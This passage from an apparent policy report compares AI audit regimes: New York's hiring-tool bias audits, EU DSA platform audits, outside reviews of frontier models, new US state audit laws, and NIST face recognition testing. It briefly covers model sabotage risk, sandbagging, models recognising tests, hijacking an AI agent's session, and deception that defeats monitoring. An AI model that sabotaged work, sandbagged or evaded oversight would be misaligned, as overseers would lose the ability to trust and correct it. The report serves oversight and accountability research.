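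Interviewees also disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor. Some thought they could advise a client on reducing bias and still audit its tool, while others thought that advice would compromise the audit. Some early audits came from another department of the employer's own company. Using the same formula for the impact ratio could not make up for these differences in data and independence.

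### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked companies.

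RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies the department had checked and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one. Because both bodies were applying the same law to the same companies, the gap suggests that there was no reliable test even for whether an employer had complied with the publication rules.

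The department had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. An agency that waits for complaints is unlikely to learn of these cases, because applicants don't know that a tool screened them.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI performs these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. In late August, a legal overview from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still treated the Comptroller's review as the main news about the law. Better enforcement would produce more published audits, but employers could still publish any ratio without failing.

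### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The EU's audit rules are much broader. Article 37 of the DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million EU users, to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round, which covered 19 services. The obligations include rules on advertising, complaints, content moderation reports, and recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections.

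The European Commission filled in the details with a delegated regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/436. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains how it works. The auditor and the platform sign an agreement on scope, access and timing. The platform must provide the data, documents, staff and computer systems that the auditor needs, and may not interfere with the choice of samples. The auditor then reaches one of three conclusions on each obligation:

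| Conclusion | Meaning | Effect on the overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | Positive if every other conclusion is positive |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor remarks on its benchmarks or suggests minor improvements | Positive with comments, unless another conclusion is negative |
| Negative | It did not comply | Negative |

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one obligation therefore gets the same overall result as one that fails fifty, so readers have to look at the separate conclusions to tell the two apart.

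Each conclusion must give "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor must state that the platform complied, which is harder to support than a statement that nothing suggested otherwise. An auditor who cannot reach this level of confidence must explain why. A platform that receives an opinion other than "positive" has one month to report how it will respond, and may reject the auditor's recommendations if it justifies an alternative.

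The DSA itself sets rules on independence. An auditor may not have sold other services to the platform in the previous 12 months, may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. New York's rules gave auditors no comparable detail on who counted as independent.

### Who chose the benchmarks

The regulation describes in detail how to report a conclusion but includes very little about what a platform has to achieve. The Commission deliberately left out common definitions and benchmarks so that good practice could develop. Major audit firms objected during the consultation, arguing that if auditors defined the criteria themselves, results would be harder to compare and auditors' independence could suffer.

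In practice, the platforms supplied many of the benchmarks. The regulation requires them to tell the auditor which benchmarks they use, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on this information. Zornetta quotes the criticism that this lets companies provide the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework".

The DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely manner. In its first audit, Facebook defined this as within 72 hours, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. The DSA also requires action against people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours.

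A company could improve its audit result by lowering its own standard, as could the vendors who set their own release rules under ISO/IEC 42001. If Facebook and a rival both answered every complaint in 60 hours, Facebook would meet its benchmark, but the rival would miss its own if it had promised 48 hours.

Holznagel argues that the real criterion is the law itself, so auditors must work out what it requires and reject a benchmark that is too weak. But when the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and its assurance report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For most obligations, EY copied the text of the law into the audit criteria column and added Meta's definition if there was one. Holznagel found no case where EY challenged such a definition.

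If auditors interpreted the law for themselves, they would sometimes disagree. Holznagel accepts this and compares it to lower courts reaching different judgments before the law settles. But courts publish their reasons, and higher courts resolve conflicts. Auditors would need something similar, such as public responses from the Commission to their interpretations. Otherwise, platforms could look for the auditor whose interpretation suits them best.

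### How the auditors differed

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, performed 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which also performs many of the New York bias audits, audited Wikipedia. Most of the auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. It covers planning, evidence and reporting but doesn't define a "timely" response. Zornetta found no clear explanation of the framework that guided the audits of X and Wikipedia.

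The largest differences concerned systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, compared how all 19 reports assessed compliance with the two articles on these risks. Most conclusions were positive or positive with comments, and only X received negative ones. Auditors generally checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, not whether it had identified the right risks.

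For four platforms (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress), the auditors declined to give conclusions on some of these duties because the Commission was already investigating them. An industry group that includes the large audit firms had recommended this, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor hadn't seen. EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook for this reason, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. Holznagel argues that Article 37 doesn't permit auditors to do this. The practice also leaves readers without an independent opinion on the duties most likely to have been violated.

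FTI faced the same situation at X and gave conclusions anyway. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. It also used readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were clear, and disclosed the benchmark. Most other auditors described their tests only in general terms.

The auditor, FTI, was not strict about everything. Zornetta notes that it found X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission preliminarily found that X was not.

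These differences do not prove that FTI was the better auditor, because X may have complied less than other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges, and no two firms audited the same platform in the same year. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, argues that without clear standards, the value of an audit depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines the key terms. The reports support this view, but only a second firm's audit of the same platform for the same period could show how much the choice of firm matters.

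X came close to providing such a comparison when it replaced FTI with BDO for the second round of audits, published in November 2025. Of the 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO, a member of the industry group, followed the group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Its report neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's criticisms, which X had declined to act on. Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it could expect BDO not to give a conclusion on those duties.

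### Recommender systems in the DSA audits

The platforms' algorithms received little scrutiny. In its audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it did not express "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. EY did compare the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system with YouTube's description of it to users, and found that the main parameters matched. The comparison is a useful check on YouTube's honesty, but it doesn't show whether the system spreads disinformation or harms teenagers.

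EY expressly declined to assess YouTube's algorithm because algorithms may not work as intended and may repeat the biases of their programmers. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them. The delegated regulation requires auditors to test an algorithm when other evidence leaves them with reasonable doubts, and Holznagel argues that public research on recommender systems should have raised such doubts. The audit firms' caution is understandable, since nobody had told them what rate of harmful recommendations would be unacceptable. But a reader could easily mistake a positive opinion on YouTube's duties for approval of its algorithm.

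### A fixed metric and open criteria compared

The two laws fix different parts of an audit:

| | Local Law 144 | DSA audits |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Impact ratio | No common metric |
| Test data | Real applicants' records, sometimes pooled; test data if there are too few | Samples and documents chosen by the auditor |
| Pass level | None | Often the platform's own benchmark |
| Conclusion | None required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
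| Who decides whether the law applies | In practice, the employer | The European Commission |
| Reports found | 18 among 391 employers (2023) | 19 from 19 services (2024) |

New York City's audits are easier to compare than the EU's because they report a common measure, the impact ratio, though they don't give a verdict. Gerchick and colleagues could put 116 audits into one dataset, count how many fell below 0.8, and notice when an auditor had used the wrong comparison group. The EU's DSA audits do give verdicts, but counting the positive ones would be much less informative, because two platforms can earn them against different benchmarks and their audits covered different periods.

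Zornetta reports that DSA auditors found material inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' transparency disclosures. An auditor who had calculated only a prescribed impact ratio would have had no reason to check whether a platform had reported its moderation decisions correctly.

Each law could adopt parts of the other without much new research. New York could specify which groups may serve as the comparison and require auditors to report ratios at the employer's actual cut-off, which would make the figures more comparable and relevant. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend published guidelines for drawing a conclusion from an audit's results.

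The Commission could start by setting common benchmarks for obligations that are easy to measure, such as the time a platform takes to answer a complaint. The first audits made several platforms' own definitions public, so the Commission can now choose from those. Benchmarks for systemic risks would take longer, because there is no obvious unit for measuring harm to elections.

Publication rates differ mainly because of who decides whether an audit is required, and metrics have little to do with it. The Commission names the platforms that need an audit, so the public knows which reports to look for, while a New York employer can decide that its own tool is exempt and publish nothing. Even a perfect benchmark for hiring tools would not help applicants if the employers with the worst results could avoid the audit this way.

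## Outside reviews of frontier models and the rules that now call for them

Outside reviewers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, examine the models or the developer's case that they are safe. Most DSA auditors, by contrast, declined to assess the platforms' algorithms. Frontier model reviewers usually work by private agreement with the developer. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and several other rules encourage outside review without requiring it. Most outside review of frontier models concerns severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and little of it concerns fairness or everyday accuracy.

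### Four outside reviews

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic had considered whether these models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might act on their own initiative in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed with that conclusion but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Anthropic published both documents.

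METR had no outside threshold to apply, so it judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. There is no agreed probability below which a risk of sabotage counts as "very low", so two competent reviewers could accept the same evidence but disagree about whether the term applies. Publishing the review helped because readers could see METR's objections as well as its verdict.

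OpenAI sought a different kind of review for gpt-oss, two models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Outsiders can retrain such models to remove their safeguards. OpenAI therefore trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and found that it stayed below the level its own safety policy calls "High". Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method but did not run the tests themselves. According to OpenAI's model card, the experts saw a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

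The gpt-oss review is an example of indirect verification. The experts could judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but OpenAI had already decided what level of danger was unacceptable.

Government institutes do more testing of their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* credits the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. In another case from 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that could let an attacker take control of the user's session. OpenAI published an account of the work and said it had fixed both within one business day.

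A working attack is a fault under almost any standard, so CAISI could report a useful result without a pass level. A pass level matters more when testers find nothing or when they measure a tendency. For example, nobody has agreed how often a model may identify a task as a possible test before its developer should delay a release, so the UK institute's figure of 96% for Claude Mythos 5.2 was neither a pass nor a fail.

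### How much outside assessments vary

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, also surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as they stood in December 2025. It found that they varied substantially in scope, access, rigour and transparency:

- *Access.* Most evaluators could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer can. A few, mainly government institutes, had also seen internal documents or the model's written reasoning.
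- *Scope.* Most assessments tested what a model could do or tended to do. Few examined the company's safeguards, decision-making or safety culture.
- *Rigour.* Effort and method differed widely, and neither companies nor evaluators usually published a detailed threat model.
- *Transparency.* Developers often left out the methods, and some did not name the evaluator.
- *Timing.* Most assessments covered one moment, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without giving evaluators new access.

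Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money. They usually work under confidential contracts, so outsiders rarely learn what a developer refused to show the evaluators.

Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing. Three are from METR, and the paper praises METR's review of Anthropic's report as one of the first frontier AI audits. But the survey is fairly critical of the contributors' own field, which makes its findings more credible.

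Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its safety and security practices, not just a model's scores. They describe four ways a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. An auditor may test the main public model and miss an internal one with fewer safeguards. The company may relax a filter after the test. Safe components may become dangerous when combined, as when a developer connects a model to tools that let it act for hours without supervision. Or the public product may be secure while the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, are easy to steal, which would let a thief run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

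The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Unintended behaviour includes harm from unreliable performance, so accuracy matters there. Discrimination between groups is not on the list, so a company could do well in such an audit even if employers who used its model to screen CVs rejected far more women than men.

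### Four levels of assurance

An audit that lasts three weeks can't support the same confidence as one that lasts three years. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Each higher level gives auditors more access and requires them to take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
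| 2: moderate | Months or longer | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and surprise visits by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

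Suppose a developer says its model refused 99% of dangerous biology requests in internal tests. At level 1, auditors run some of their own tests and read the documents they receive, but largely accept the company's statements about its internal work.

At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the internal tests to check that the company ran them as described. They also use some access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can discover whether the company reported only its favourable results.

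Auditors at level 3 follow training and releases as they happen and may investigate any part of the company. The company would find it hard to hide another version of the model that refused only 60% of the same requests. Auditors at level 4 assume that the company may be trying to deceive them, so they also check the hardware and the systems that produce its records. The paper suggests that governments may one day need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

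The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 only level 1 was in use, and some professions would not call work at that level an audit. The paper projected that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

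These levels describe how sure an auditor is, from tentative evidence at level 1 to near certainty at level 4, not how safe the company has to be. A level 4 audit could establish that a developer follows a very lax policy, so a buyer needs to know both the level and the criterion.

Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards to judge companies against. They also want auditors to be free to define metrics and criteria, rather than only confirm the measures a company has already chosen. This would make it harder for developers to choose flattering tests, but two auditors could choose different metrics, and their reports might then not be comparable even at the same assurance level.

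### The new rules compared

The rules differ on whether they require an outside review and what it must examine. None sets a general pass level for accuracy, fairness, robustness or security.

| Rule | Compulsory? | What the auditor judges | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | Compliance and internal controls | The act and the developer's own framework |
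| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No new duty to have an audit | Internal controls, processes or systems | State law, using recognised standards where they exist |
| Virginia HB 797 | No | Nothing yet | The act only orders a study |
| White House accord | No | Whether the developer's controls work | No common criteria |
| EU code of practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Severe risks from the model | Criteria set by the developer |

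### Illinois: yearly audits against the developer's own framework

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for these developers, but neither state required an audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such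 as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition excludes harms such as a model unfairly rejecting a million job applicants.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and how it protects model weights from theft. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

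The developer chooses the thresholds, as vendors choose their own release rules under ISO/IEC 42001. A developer that followed a lax framework could therefore get a better audit result than one that broke a strict framework, even if its model was more dangerous.

The same section of the act does give auditors a more definite rule to check, since it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. If a developer announced that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, but its own tests showed that it could, the auditor would have grounds to report a violation. An auditor who checked only that the developer had a framework would miss the violation.

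Under the independence rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. Auditors must also have relevant competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company published in redacted form. To protect secrets, the company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid copying. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must include the auditor's method and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether anyone tested a model.

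The act does not require such testing or specify an assurance level. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the established auditing standards deal mainly with evidence, independence and reporting. They set no limit on a model's knowledge of weapons. One audit firm could therefore interview staff and read documents while another repeated the developer's tests, and both could claim to have met the act's requirements.

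Cost is a weak reason to choose the lighter audit. The paper roughly estimates that a level 2 audit would cost about 0.2% of the smallest covered company's yearly revenue. A yearly audit is probably frequent enough for governance and internal controls, which change slowly, but a developer may release several models between audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends additional reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

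### California: rules for auditors, but no new duty to be audited

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for qualified auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register. Both define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

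This definition does not cover a general test of accuracy or fairness. If a state law required the vendor of a hiring tool to keep records of complaints, the definition would cover an audit of the vendor's record-keeping. It probably would not cover an audit that only measured how often the tool rejected qualified applicants, unless a state law required controls on such errors. The auditor's criteria therefore depend on what other California laws require.

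Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how auditors can become "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must tell the agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency will consider their expertise, staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. It must prepare procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

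The agency does not have to choose one benchmark, so two designated organisations could test the same risk in different ways. SB 813 could still help auditors agree. The agency must consider existing standards, align its criteria with established auditing rules where practicable, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations must send the agency and the legislature yearly summaries of their standards and methods. After a few years, officials should be able to see which methods most auditors use, which researchers could only guess at from earlier surveys of auditors.

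SB 813 does not require companies to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives developers a modest reason to pay for an audit.

Accounts of SB 813 differ partly because legislators changed it. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that would have created a state commission. That version's definition of a covered audit included assessments under an "advanced safety standard", which might have led auditors to judge a system's safety directly. The enacted law has neither the commission nor that part of the definition.

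AB 1405, which deals with auditors' conduct, requires the state to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The ban applies only to covered audits, although *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the laws, describes it as covering any AI audit by an unregistered person.

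*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards appropriate to the system, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Legislators evidently expected that suitable standards might not exist. Either way, when auditors register, they must list any standards they apply and give the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid, although they may redact trade secrets.

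Reports must state the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. They must also disclose anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence. This helps prevent vague reports. An auditor who lacked demographic data for most applicants, as happened in New York, would have to disclose this in a covered audit's report. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

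Registered auditors may not examine their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had an important role at the company in what is being audited during the previous 12 months. They also may not seek a job with the company during the audit. Accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's rules. The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, but registration does not test an auditor's skill, and the register must include a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

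Other laws will probably create much of the demand for these audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 1119, signed on 10 September, which requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". That may well be right about legislation, but the compulsory audits in Illinois and the register in California come after 2027.

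### Virginia: a study of whether the metrics exist

Virginia's HB 797, as introduced in January 2026, would have let organisations apply to a state agency for a licence to verify AI systems, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The governor approved a much weaker version on 8 April.

The enacted text, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only requires a legislative commission to study whether the state should develop a framework for such organisations. The commission had to consider "the availability of identifiable and measurable metrics to determine levels of risk", along with existing standards, methods for checking safeguards, other states' practices and the cost. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

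WilmerHale lists Virginia among the states with an AI auditing framework, which overstates what the act does. Legislators could still create a licence later. Because Virginia is first asking what auditors can measure, it is less likely to license them to certify something they can't measure, but in the meantime the act imposes no outside checks on AI companies.

### The White House accord: independence without a definition

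On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord that Mascellino reported. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", though it leaves room for federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

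Under the accord, outside auditors or evaluators assess whether a developer's controls work. In-house teams deal with the risks they identify, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response. Auditors need a target to judge whether a control works, but the accord provides no common one. A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests would meet a 90% target but not a 99% one.

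Desai, who criticised the accord for not defining auditors or independence, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then evaluates them. The firm may also agree to leave major risks out of its review, and customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest, use open methods and have the quality of their work independently checked.

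Desai's firm sells such assessments, but the example is still good. California's lawmakers evidently took the same problem seriously, since AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating their own work. But stricter entry rules would not set a target for the filter to meet.

The accord is also unlikely to replace the audits in Illinois, because it is a voluntary promise. The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to comply through a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

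### The EU code: outside tests of the model

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring tests of the model itself. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. These duties are separate from the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

The code's chapter on safety and security concerns "systemic risks", including help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Signatories agree to test their models for these risks and to have qualified, independent evaluators test them too. An evaluator under the code may therefore have to find out what a model can do, while an auditor in Illinois could conclude, without running the model, that a company followed its framework.

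The code lets a company go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already gone through the code's process. The second is when the company looked early enough and found no one qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives companies less reason to help train more.

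The code covers more kinds of risk than the American laws that *Frontier AI Auditing* compared it with. According to the paper, the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms. California's and New York's earlier laws on frontier developers fully cover only information security.

Signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They have to define measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explain why they would accept a model at a given level. An evaluator might find that a model completes 30% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack, and the company would compare that figure with its own limit. The EU's AI Office can question a limit that looks too high, but the code does not set a common one, so one company could accept a 30% result that another would treat as a reason not to release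 its model.

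## Face recognition testing as a comparison, and the case for and against common tests

Frontier developers can set their own limits, but companies that build face recognition software have a common test. NIST, the US measurement institute, runs the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test. It tests every developer's software on the same photographs, using the same procedure and error measures. Its record offers some evidence on whether other kinds of AI could have a common test and how much one would help.

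### How NIST runs the test

A face recognition algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. In *verification*, or one-to-one (1:1) matching, the software compares one face with one photo, such as a traveller's face with a passport photo. In *identification*, or one-to-many (1:N) search, it compares one face with a gallery, such as a collection of mugshots.

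The software can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so a vendor could achieve an FMR of zero by rejecting everybody. NIST therefore reports the FNMR at a threshold that gives a stated FMR, such as 1 in 100,000.

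Searching a gallery of faces raises the chance of a false match, just as repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If software with a false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000 compares a person's face one by one with those of 10,000 other people, it has about a 26% chance of at least one false match. Some algorithms search in other ways, so NIST tests identification separately.

Developers send NIST compiled software that uses an interface NIST specifies. NIST (2020) treats each program as a black box and doesn't describe how it works. NIST runs the software on photographs that the developers never see. According to NIST, a developer may submit only one algorithm every four months, which leaves few chances to tune it to the test by trial and error.

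The 2021 rules in NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* forbid anonymous entries, and NIST publishes all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives the software. Employers in New York, by contrast, could pay for a bias audit, see the result and then decline to publish it.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

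In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured how error rates differed by sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots and photos from immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the other photos the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

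False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. A factor of 100 could mean that a passport gate wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 100,000 from one group and 1 in 1,000 from another. In the immigration photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. False positives were also more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

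Grother and colleagues criticised most academic studies for equalising the false positive rate across groups before comparing false negatives. These studies give each group its own threshold, which removes the largest disparity from the results. Real systems nearly always apply one threshold to everybody.

In *Outsider Oversight*, a review of evidence on audits in many industries, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) blame NIST for not measuring demographic differences in its common test before 2019. They credit the change to Gender Shades, an outside audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. Grother and colleagues object that people wrongly cite such studies as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task, but say they did their own work to look for similar effects.

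### Results since then

NIST found that 0.2% of face recognition searches failed to return the right person in 2018, down from 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. In March 2025, an algorithm that ranked only 11th in its category put the right person first in 99.93% of searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The test compared webcam photos with 1.6 million mugshots and counted only searches for people who were among those mugshots.

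The leaders change often. As of mid-February 2026, an algorithm from QazSmartVision had the lowest false negative rate in several identification categories (Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*). In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most scenarios, including a search of 12 million people. A month later, a little-known American company, TrueSight Laboratories, moved up the rankings (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*).

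The top verification algorithms now get similar results on the established tests. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, describes competition moving to demographic differences and difficult photos. But disparities between groups persist (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*), even though they have been published for seven years. They may be hard to fix, though in 2019 some very accurate identification algorithms already had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

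NIST has not settled on one measure of fairness. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several draft measures, including the worst group's false match rate divided by either the best group's rate or the average. These measures can rank algorithms differently. Suppose algorithm A makes 1, 1, 1 and 20 false matches per million comparisons in four groups, and algorithm B makes 1, 10, 10 and 30. A looks fairer than B on worst-to-best (20 against 30) but less fair on worst-to-average (3.5 against 2.4).

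The test also has no general pass level for use. Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reports that in October 2026 NIST began requiring new entrants to the identification test to reach a minimum accuracy in verification first. This requirement determines who may take the test, not whether an airport should buy the product. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* notes that many public and private contracts expect or require a NIST evaluation. Buyers can therefore set their own pass levels using results that are at least comparable.

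### Why a common test was possible

Face recognition has several advantages that other kinds of AI lack:

| Condition | Face recognition | Hiring tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Decide whether two photos show the same person | Find suitable people for many kinds of job | Almost anything a user can ask |
| Known correct answers | Records of who is in each photo | Unknown for most rejected applicants | Known for arithmetic, but often not for advice |
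| Comparable output | A similarity score | Scores, rankings or rejections | Free text and actions |
| Trusted public tester | NIST | None | Government institutes, mainly for severe risks |
| Secret test data | NIST runs the software itself | Possible, but CVs contain personal data | Harder if the model runs only on the developer's servers |

One successful test can't show which of these conditions are essential. A government willing to pay could provide a public tester and secret data for hiring tools, but it would have more trouble finding out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, or getting a hospital and a warehouse to agree on what makes a good applicant.

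Parts of a hiring tool are much closer to face recognition. An agency could write thousands of fictional CVs, keep them secret, and check whether each tool reads the dates and qualifications correctly. It could also put the same CV into several layouts and measure how much the score changes. Those tests would cover some aspects of accuracy and robustness but would not show whether the tool picks good employees.

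### What the face recognition test leaves out

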